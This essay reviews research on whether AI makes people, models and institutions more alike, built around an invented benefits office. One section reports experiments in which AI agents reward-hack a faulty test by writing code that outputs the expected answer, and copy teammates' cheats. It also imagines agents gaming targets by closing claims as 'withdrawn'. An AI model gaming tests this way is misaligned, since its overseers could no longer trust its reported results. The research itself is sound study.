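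Death still removes leaders despite present AI, but how much difference this makes is uncertain. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. Staff turnover is a milder version of the same process, and AI may weaken its effect, since a scoring rule can remain in use after everyone who understood it has left. Vendors often replace their models, so the rule most likely to last is one the office chose itself, such as suspending every claim that scores above 80.

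Present AI most clearly strengthens one source of instability, which is technological and social change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite as examples of such change agriculture, which favoured hierarchy by bringing larger groups together, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. Schools, courts and employers are now revising long-standing routines because of AI. This makes lock-in less likely while the change continues, though some of the new routines may later be hard to remove.

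Rebellions have often succeeded because soldiers or police joined them or stood aside. Present AI probably weakens this check on governments somewhat, because automated surveillance lets fewer officials watch more people, and replacing officials with software leaves fewer people who might refuse an order. The check remains because governments still need people to make arrests and guard buildings. Protesters can also use AI to translate, publicise and organise.

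Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's conclusion concerns AI far more advanced than today's, able to match any human at every task, so it is not evidence that a fraud scorer in 2026 can make a council impossible to change. With such AI, they argue, a dominant government could use loyal machines in place of soldiers who might rebel, and entrust its goals to systems that never age. It could check those systems against copies of the original to prevent its goals from drifting. A world government would face no foreign rivals, and a dominant coalition could stop new technology from helping a challenger to overtake it. They claim that this would be feasible but do not estimate how likely it is.

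Part of their reasoning does apply to slower processes. They point out that a group need not make an institution permanent all at once. It could invest enough to keep the institution stable for a few decades and use that time to extend its life further, so there might never be a clear moment when lock-in happened. The invented council also extends its arrangement one contract renewal at a time, although nobody there is trying to make it permanent.

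### The cases that people remember

These comparisons come from a selected sample. People still write about the corn blight because it was a disaster, but Jönsson notes that most of the world's cultivated land is planted with one species per field, and most of those fields produce an ordinary harvest in most years. Looking only at famous failures makes uniformity seem more dangerous than it usually is. Selection can also make it seem less dangerous, because an arrangement that does moderate harm for a century without a crisis may never become famous, and its victims may not know that anyone ever considered an alternative.

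Causes are easier to separate in some of these cases than in others. Nobody can rerun European history with the Roman empire intact, and Europe and China differed in geography, religion and much else besides their number of states. Oil researchers can compare many countries and years, but oil was not assigned at random. The corn blight is unusual because researchers tested one step with a proper control. Worf and his colleague Deane Arny planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for the Texas trait, and only the plants with the trait were susceptible to the disease the two were studying.

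That trial established why the plants were vulnerable to one disease, but it could not show why an industry had put the same trait into most of a national crop, or whether it would have changed course without a disaster. To learn how often uniform systems become entrenched, researchers would need to identify such systems at the time of adoption, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and follow all of them, including the ones that were quietly replaced.

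## Experiments on whether AI makes people and systems more alike

Researchers can easily give an AI writing assistant to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers, whereas the Texas trait was not assigned to American farms at random. Such trials test part of link 3, the loss of cultural diversity. Tests of the models themselves bear more on link 4, because models that give similar answers may also make the same mistakes.

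### Writers who share an assistant

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers story ideas from GPT-4. These writers' stories were better on average than those of unaided writers but more similar to one another, which a reader could notice only by comparing the stories.

An assistant can also change what its users think. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue for one side. It affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a later survey.

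*IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues with thousands of realistic writing requests to make about 2.5 million prompts. The models it tested had strikingly similar slants on the vast majority of issues. This suggests that rival assistants lean in similar directions, so their effects on a whole society are less likely to cancel out, as they might partly do if their slants differed.

AI suggestions do not push everyone equally towards a common style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics from their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western writing styles, and the Americans had larger efficiency gains.

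In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 use a chatbot, and about half of those relied on it heavily. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay.

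Their second test avoids that problem. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three companies' models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small revisions that went in many directions, while the models made larger ones that all moved the essays the same way, even when told to correct only the grammar. One model given that instruction removed the "perhaps" from a student's statement that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars.

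### Supplying the idea or polishing it

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviewed 28 studies with 8,214 participants. When people worked with AI, their ideas were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a large effect. This is an average, and newer trials show that the effect depends on how people use the AI.

Dong and Yakura (2026) ran the most informative experiment, reported in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They recruited 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers, to invent metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group worked alone. Another saw five AI-generated metaphors before writing and could copy, adapt or ignore them. The third invented their own metaphors and got AI help only with the sentence explaining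 each one.

To measure variety, Dong and Yakura used software that turns each metaphor into a list of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar lists. They then compared each metaphor with the average of the others on the same topic. A higher score means a less varied set:

| Writers | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI helped explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
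| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

For native speakers, AI ideas raised the score by 0.036, more than the original gap of about 0.024 between native and non-native writers. AI help with explanations made the explanations more alike but had no clear effect on the metaphors, so the writers kept their own ideas and lost some of their own wording. The gap between native and non-native writers also seemed to close when AI supplied the ideas, but this could have been due to chance.

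Another 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing which writers had used AI. The AI ideas raised ratings for aptness and explanation by 3 to 4 points out of 100, and native speakers also gained about 5 points for novelty. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the ideas, even though the metaphors as a whole became less varied. Link 1 depends on a similar incentive, since the benefits director gains from a purchase whose downsides fall mostly on others.

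Some ways of using AI can preserve or increase the diversity of people's ideas. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants thought up new uses for everyday objects after reading examples. When the examples mixed some AI ideas with human ones, participants' own ideas became more diverse but no more or less creative on average. Dong and Yakura's writers, by contrast, saw only AI ideas and could submit them. An exploratory analysis in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that the range of ideas narrowed when the AI made suggestions or led the work, but not when it asked questions.

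Designers could therefore do a good deal to preserve variety. It is less certain that anyone would pay for such a design, since buyers of the software usually see only the quality of individual pieces.

### Groups that need to agree

Councils and juries hold discussions in order to reach some convergence. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, an AI system that reads people's opinions on a political question, drafts a statement they might all accept, and revises it after they criticise it. It found common ground better than human mediators did, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised drafts gave the minority somewhat more than its share.

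That result is hard to count as lost diversity, because people who disagreed had their views put to the others. It could help a council like the one described earlier, whose three members could not agree on what should replace the fraud scorer.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system helped people think through their opinions before a group discussion. During the discussion, the gap between the two most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 points, compared with 0.37 in groups without this preparation. Individuals changed their minds by about the same amount overall in both conditions. The experiment does not show whether the tighter agreement came from people weighing the arguments better or from the AI steering them.

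*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways for AI to support a minority view, using 96 Koreans in groups of three senior members and one junior. An AI system that posted its own objections to the majority view improved the atmosphere. Another version reworded the junior member's private objections and posted them without saying whose they were. Junior members then participated more but felt less safe, because the seniors dismissed the messages as coming from a machine. An institution might likewise dismiss a fault that a caseworker reported through such a system.

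Replacing people entirely with AI removes more disagreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave AI agents the starting beliefs of real participants, and the agents reached nearly total agreement, while the human groups did not. Dong and Yakura created a simulated writer for each participant, matched on traits such as age, education and native language. Even the best simulation had only about three-quarters of the variety of the unaided human writers. A council that tested a new rule on simulated claimants would probably miss some kinds of complaint that real claimants would raise.

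### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether models resemble one another. It used 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, and each model answered every request 50 times. On a similarity scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, a single model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek and OpenAI models both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. In the paper's main example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to form just two clusters, one about rivers and the other about weavers.

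Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that the illustration is wrong. In the original researchers' data from 43 models, 90 per cent of the answers about time mentioned a river and only about 3 per cent mentioned weaving. The rest were a long list of rare comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The correction doesn't make the models look more original, since one dominant answer is more uniform than two.

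Their criticism of the measurements is more serious. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they look far more alike than answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with clearly different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs also scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all pairs in one of the original tests. The models do seem to repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison implied.

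Jiang and colleagues also didn't measure how much people's answers to the same requests vary. People may give similar answers too; they have compared time to a river since antiquity, for example. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from chatbots.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids most of these difficulties by asking for single words. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests, eight times each, and counted exact matches. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers to "Name a tree", and "serendipity" made up 46 per cent of the answers when models were asked simply to pick a word.

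For 20 of the categories, older psychological studies recorded the first word that came to people's minds. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of people's, and its share was larger among the models in 18 of the 20 categories. The comparison is imperfect because the people were American students around 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could. It is still the best evidence here that models are more uniform than people, at least for one-word answers. Naming the same tree does no harm in itself, and these results fall well short of showing that models would make the same mistake about a benefit claim.

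Rewording a request can make models' answers less alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave models the role of a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. But when Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, the request partly created a new consensus, and 44 per cent of the answers were "durian".

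How easily companies could make their models differ depends on where the similarity comes from. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace it to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They took a model that had completed only this stage and taught it to follow instructions, including one example that compared time to a sandwich. That example had almost no effect, and the model still compared time to a river in almost half of its responses. Five to seven copies of the example were enough to change this habit, so later training can introduce a new answer.

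Parikh's results are also consistent with later training having an effect. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model share the first stage of training, but one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while the other did so in only seven. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have become more conventional, while some recent Claude models have become less so. The similarity can therefore change, though a company has little reason to reduce it unless customers want something different.

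### Why a second vendor may repeat the first one's mistakes

Shared mistakes matter more for link 4 than shared metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two public leaderboards on which models answer multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

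Models from the same company agreed with each other more than models from different companies did. But more accurate models also had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If an office switches to a competitor's best model, the new model's errors may therefore be less independent of the old one's than the office expects.

The 60 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than random choice implies. The figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, and does not measure how often that happened. This limits its relevance to a fraud decision with only two outcomes. Two systems that both misjudge a claim necessarily make the same mistake, so the useful measure is how often they misjudge the same claims.

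Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions. When one model rated an applicant higher or lower than a human did, others tended to do the same. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since a careless rating would make every model look wrong in the same direction.

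Suppose the benefits office and the appeals tribunal each misjudge 100 claims in every 1,000. If their errors were independent, the tribunal would correct 90 of the office's 100 mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would correct only 45. The tribunal's own error rate would be the same in both cases, so checking it separately would not reveal the difference.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job and rightly rejected. But the simulation shows that applying to 20 employers can do little to help someone whom the models misjudge in the same way, which is a practical effect of the monoculture that Kleinberg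 and Raghavan modelled.

This is not a reason for an office to choose a worse model for the sake of variety. Two models that are each wrong on 3 per cent of claims will both be wrong on at most 3 per cent, whereas two models that are each wrong on 20 per cent, with independent errors, will both be wrong on 4 per cent. But an office that wants an independent check has to test whether the second system errs on the same cases, and a human reviewer or a simple written rule may be a better check than another language model.

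### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many organisations now give work to teams of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision and build on one another's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether misconduct can spread through such teams, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the automatic tests was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. The agent could report the fault, submit honest work that would fail, or break its instructions and cheat by writing code that produced whatever the test expected.

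Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7 per cent cheated when they worked alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Agents still copied a cheat after it had been caught. A note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The record showed agents how to cheat as well as signalling approval, so they could still copy a method that had been rejected.

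Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if nobody had marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 per cent if the record showed it as accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

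An office staffed by such agents could go wrong in a way that an office of 120 caseworkers probably would not. Suppose one agent learns to meet its target by closing difficult claims as "withdrawn", which the system counts as completed. Other agents could copy the trick within hours, and the director's figures would improve. An auditor who later corrected those cases would also need to remove them from the record that the agents consult.

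The results depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Models can therefore behave very differently even if their factual errors are correlated, and a team of mixed models might include some agents that refuse to copy a cheat. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so a buyer could not rely on the brand. Vaid's experiments covered only programming tasks with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

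### Persistence, populations and reversal

Most of the trials with people lasted less than an hour, but *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) had 61 students do creative tasks for a week. Half of them used ChatGPT for the middle five days, and everyone worked without it on the seventh day and again a month after the experiment. The ChatGPT group's advantage in creativity disappeared as soon as they lost access, but their ideas remained more alike. After a month, the average similarity was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other group.

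The evidence for that lasting similarity is weak because it comes from a single task, finding uses for a sponge. The gap between the groups was also twice as large after a month as on the seventh day. An effect of ChatGPT would more naturally fade, so chance may explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues describe the loss of the creative advantage as a warning about dependence, but five days of help did not measurably damage the students' ability, since they did no worse than those who had never used ChatGPT.

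Change across a whole population is even harder to test, because in ordinary life AI users and non-users read and imitate one another. Unaided writers might pick up the assistant's habits, or deliberately avoid them once they became common. The models in these experiments also stayed the same throughout, so the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, in which a model learns from people it has already influenced, could not occur. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) notes that earlier work on uniformity in models' creative answers examined particular models at one moment and did not track change over time. Unaided comparison groups are also getting harder to find, and Dong and Yakura had to end 24 sessions in theirs because participants kept switching to other windows.

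Reversal is the least studied of the three. Liu and colleagues took ChatGPT away from individual students, who still had their original skills. None of these experiments removed an AI system from an organisation that had already dismissed the people who used to do the work. Vaid's agents were much easier to reset. When new agents took over with only the previous agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated on the next problem, close to the 32 per cent of agents that had never seen any cheating. A manager who discovered the cheating could start again with new agents and an empty record, but the benefits office cannot replace 75 missing caseworkers that way.

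## Studies of language, ideas and research since AI came into wide use

### Bends in a year of chat logs

Trials with volunteers cannot show whether people who use chatbots in ordinary life are becoming more alike. Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a third-party website. They were looking for the loop in their theorem, in which people and an AI system keep repeating each other's beliefs back. If the loop exists, people's messages should become less varied over time, and the decline should steepen whenever a version of the model trained on newer human data replaces the old one.

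A language model first extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations. Software then arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips of the branches and broad groups near the trunk. Two concepts are close if a small branch contains both. "Eviction" and "rent arrears" might share a branch of a few hundred concepts, while "eviction" and "photosynthesis" might have only the whole tree in common. The score for a set of messages is

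diversity = 1 − log(average of whole tree ÷ smallest shared branch) ÷ log(whole tree)

where the average covers random pairs of concepts, and the tree and branches are measured by the number of concepts they contain. A score of 1 means that the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means that they are all identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if every pair shared a branch of 1,000.

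This formula gives a lot of weight to repetition. If one pair in 1,000 were the same concept twice and all the other pairs were unrelated, the score would also be about 0.5, so a popular prompt that many people copy could lower it sharply. Qiu and colleagues identified 97,809 conversations with stock openings, most of which seemed to come from software using the site as a free service. Diversity among GPT-3.5 conversations fell over the year when these were included, but rose when they were removed.

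The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the two models for different tasks, but concede that this would not explain such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

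They then looked for a bend in the trend on the day the site switched to each new version. Most other influences, such as people's growing familiarity with chatbots, change smoothly, so a sudden bend suggests that the switch had an effect. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates with enough data. Other measures were less consistent. For the later of the two GPT-3.5 updates, none of the three alternative measures of value-laden diversity showed a significant fall, and one tended upwards.

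A further test was limited to the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for differences between users, language and time. Diversity fell after updates on all six versions of the measure, but only two falls were statistically significant. On the main measure, p was .07, so chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 7 per cent of the time.

Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They could not rule out every other influence that changed over time, and they do not know why the drops occurred. The GPT-4 data have a four-month gap, and users' messages show what people ask a chatbot about, which may differ from what they believe. Even if the updates did reduce diversity, the cause might be some change in the model other than learning from users. Thejaswi and colleagues show that such learning need not reduce variety. In their model of writing style, retraining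 a shared AI system on its users' text changes the style they move towards, but not how much they differ, provided they all conform equally. Qiu and colleagues propose a better test, in which a browser extension would alter a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users.

### Wording, ideas and values

People can come to use more similar wording while still disagreeing about almost everything. Their ideas converge when they come to consider the same explanations, questions or methods. Their values converge when they come to judge the same things to be fair, important or worth making sacrifices for.

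Course correction depends much more on differences in ideas and values than on differences in wording. Suppose every claimant in the invented city uses a chatbot to write to the benefits office. If the letters share the same polite phrases but one mentions the harvest and another a sick child, a caseworker can still discover that the scorer scores seasonal workers wrongly. If everyone at the office assumes that irregular pay indicates fraud, nobody will look for another explanation. If everyone considers wrongful suspensions acceptable in exchange for savings, the office may discover the error and not fix it.

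An edit to style can also change meaning. In the editing experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, a model removed "perhaps" from a student's essay, which made the claim stronger. Convergence in values can be an improvement, as when a society comes to agree that slavery is wrong, but a mistaken shared judgement is harder to correct when few people remain to dispute it.

Computer programs make it easier to separate expression from ideas, because two programs can use the same method with entirely different variable names. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 programs that people published for 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where entrants try to make the most accurate predictions from data. Burtch measured the programs' similarity in two ways, by comparing their text and by using software trained to recognise what code is meant to do. Burtch checked both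 measures on artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles. The text measure put programs closer together when they shared a naming style, while the other measure did so when they shared a method.

Burtch found that entries to the same contest became more alike in their text after ChatGPT's release, with no significant change in their approach. The same was true of people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of beginners does not explain the result. Variable names and routines for loading data and drawing charts converged most, but the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not.

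The clearest example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Programmers have long liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 was growing by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release. Burtch's regression implies that it grew by about 1.2 points a month afterwards, and by May 2026 it was 91.9 per cent.

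Another analysis by Burtch qualifies the finding that approaches stayed diverse. Burtch estimated how much AI entrants used in each contest from the style of their code comments. In contests with more AI use, entries were more alike in both text and approach, though the effect on approach was about half as large.

Burtch's explanation is that people converge on the choices they delegate. For example, a contestant may tell an AI assistant which algorithm to use but let it name the variables. Approaches could converge too if people cared only about the result or trusted the AI's judgement more than their own. The benefits director, who asked for less fraud and left the method to a vendor, is in that position. Kaggle contestants also have a reason to be original, because they win by doing better than everyone else, whereas a council gains little from an original way to assess claims.

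Kaggle has another safeguard that the benefits office lacks. The organisers base the final ranking on hidden data, which exposes methods that worked only on the public data. Burtch found that performance dropped more on the hidden data in contests whose entries were more alike. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if similar programs shared blind spots.

### AI's words in human speech

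Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tested whether words that ChatGPT uses unusually often have spread to unscripted speech, where people cannot paste in a chatbot's text. They used software to exclude podcast episodes that sounded scripted and analysed the remaining 824,634. They compared the use of each word with that of a blend of words that ChatGPT does not use unusually often and that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release.

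In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent above the expected level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It did not rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, although the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

By the most recent months of data, use of "delve" had fallen to 15 per cent below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below it in a sample covering all subjects. People had begun to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected, perhaps because fewer listeners associate them with AI.

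Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern in its vocabulary.

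The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can change how people speak without their noticing, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence of lost diversity, because the podcast data showed no matching decline in the words ChatGPT tends not to use. People may just have added words to their vocabulary. The decline of "delve" also shows that people can quickly reverse a shared habit once they notice it, though changing one word takes almost no effort.

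### The range of scientific research

The most widely cited evidence about ideas comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. They examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI, mostly machine-learning methods older than chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Among scientists who went on to lead research projects, those who used AI did so 1.37 years sooner.

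The study compared the range of topics using software that places papers on similar subjects close together. A batch of AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range than a batch of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another. If this means that researchers read less of one another's work, they may be slower to notice that their results conflict.

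The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so it does not mean that science as a whole has lost that share of its topics. Papers that share any specialised method, such as electron microscopy, might cluster in the same way. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Their best explanation is that AI works where data are plentiful, so researchers who use it concentrate on those subjects. Narrowing would become a larger problem if careers and funding drew many more scientists to the same subjects.

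Hao and colleagues also found that teams using AI had fewer junior scientists, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 in other teams. Junior scientists who used AI were more likely to become project leaders and less likely to leave research. The field could still be worse off if fewer people overall learn to do the work that AI now does.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found much less change. The variety of topics stayed almost constant in physics and mathematics. It declined in computer science, but the decline began years before ChatGPT, as researchers concentrated on deep learning. Health and life science papers seemed to converge faster after 2022, but most of that change disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing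 and authors' contributions.

Scientists' wording did change after 2022, with 796 of 14,484 common words becoming markedly more frequent and 199 less frequent. The result for topics is reassuring about science as a whole, but it could miss narrowing within a specialism, because two randomly chosen papers share so little vocabulary that the measure is always close to its maximum.

AI may help scientists produce unusual work. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) studied more than a million papers and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Its measure of creativity combines novelty with citations, so some of the advantage may reflect the popularity of AI research. This result is compatible with Hao and colleagues' finding, because a paper can combine earlier ideas in an unusual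 way while many other papers apply similar methods to the same data.

AI systems now propose research ideas as well as analysing data. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that the ideas they proposed covered a range 7.5 per cent narrower than that of human papers in the same research areas. Using different language models closed only about a third of the gap. A laboratory that relied on several AI systems might therefore still overlook directions that human researchers would have explored.

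Funding bodies could make such a tendency last. Ding and colleagues cite evidence from the US National Institutes of Health that proposals written with AI are more likely to be funded but less distinct from earlier research. However, *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the consequences differ between agencies. Researchers who used AI in their National Institutes of Health proposals went on to publish somewhat more papers, though not more highly cited ones, while those who used it in National Science Foundation proposals published no more than others did.

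### Old problems solved in mathematics

Mathematics has recently moved faster than ever, in contrast to the subtitle of Qiu and colleagues' paper, "Stagnation by Algorithm". According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AI systems and mathematicians who relied heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

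In October, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 21 per cent of the results as counterexamples, so the work involved more than searching for cases that disprove a conjecture. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two problems "so different, they could not be farther apart". An AI system that applies a technique across distant subjects can widen the range of ideas that people consider.

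This is strong evidence against a general claim that AI makes knowledge stagnate. It is less informative about which questions people will ask in future, because mathematicians had already posed these problems. Mistakes are also unusually easy to correct in mathematics, because a proof, unlike the fairness of a benefits rule, can be checked line by line, and software can do much of the checking. Within four days of OpenAI's release, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs.

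Progress on old problems could continue while people's understanding declines. Aaronson (2026) argues in *The Mathocalypse* that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could put them to many other uses, some of them practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of research, unless people are content to leave both understanding and application to AI.

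### People who hand over their judgement

There is much less evidence about values than about wording or research topics. The closest large study is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at Anthropic. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that might lead people to believe something false or to let Claude make a moral judgement or personal decision for them.

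A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded each of these risks in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For moral judgements, "mild" meant occasionally asking for the AI system's opinion, and "severe" meant systematically relying on the system to decide what was right. More than 95 per cent of the grades were within one step of a human's grade. This test is lenient because "mild" is within one step of every grade except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

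A severe risk of false belief appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Severe cases of the other two risks were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 per cent of those about society and culture, and less than 1 per cent of those about software. In a typical case, someone asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude gave a firm verdict on them or on someone they knew.

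Most of these figures concern the potential for harm. People showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and in 0.018 per cent they showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by regretting a message that Claude had written. Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of someone adopting a moral judgement that conflicted with their values, but such a change would be hard to detect because a person who had absorbed the AI system's values might not regret it.

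Among more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe risks became more common over time, especially from about June 2025. They also increased within the most affected subjects, so a change in what people talked about cannot fully explain the rise. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it.

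Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Training AI models to win approval could therefore encourage people to hand over more of their judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged answers that could have this effect.

The study shows that some people ask a chatbot moral questions and accept its answers, where they might once have asked friends who disagreed. It does not show that people's values are becoming more alike, which would require following the same people over time. Suppose a thousand claimants in the invented city ask the same chatbot whether a suspended payment is unfair enough to appeal. If it advises them to wait, the office will receive fewer appeals and may take longer to discover its mistake about seasonal workers.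 If it encourages them to appeal, the office may discover the mistake sooner than it would have without AI.

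## Cases of institutions that run on shared or automated decisions

### One vendor for 156 employers

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4,197,168 job applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Software from one vendor, pymetrics, screened every application.

Applicants played short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The models did not recommend 42 per cent of applications. Positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, so an employer was unlikely to look again at the ones that were not recommended.

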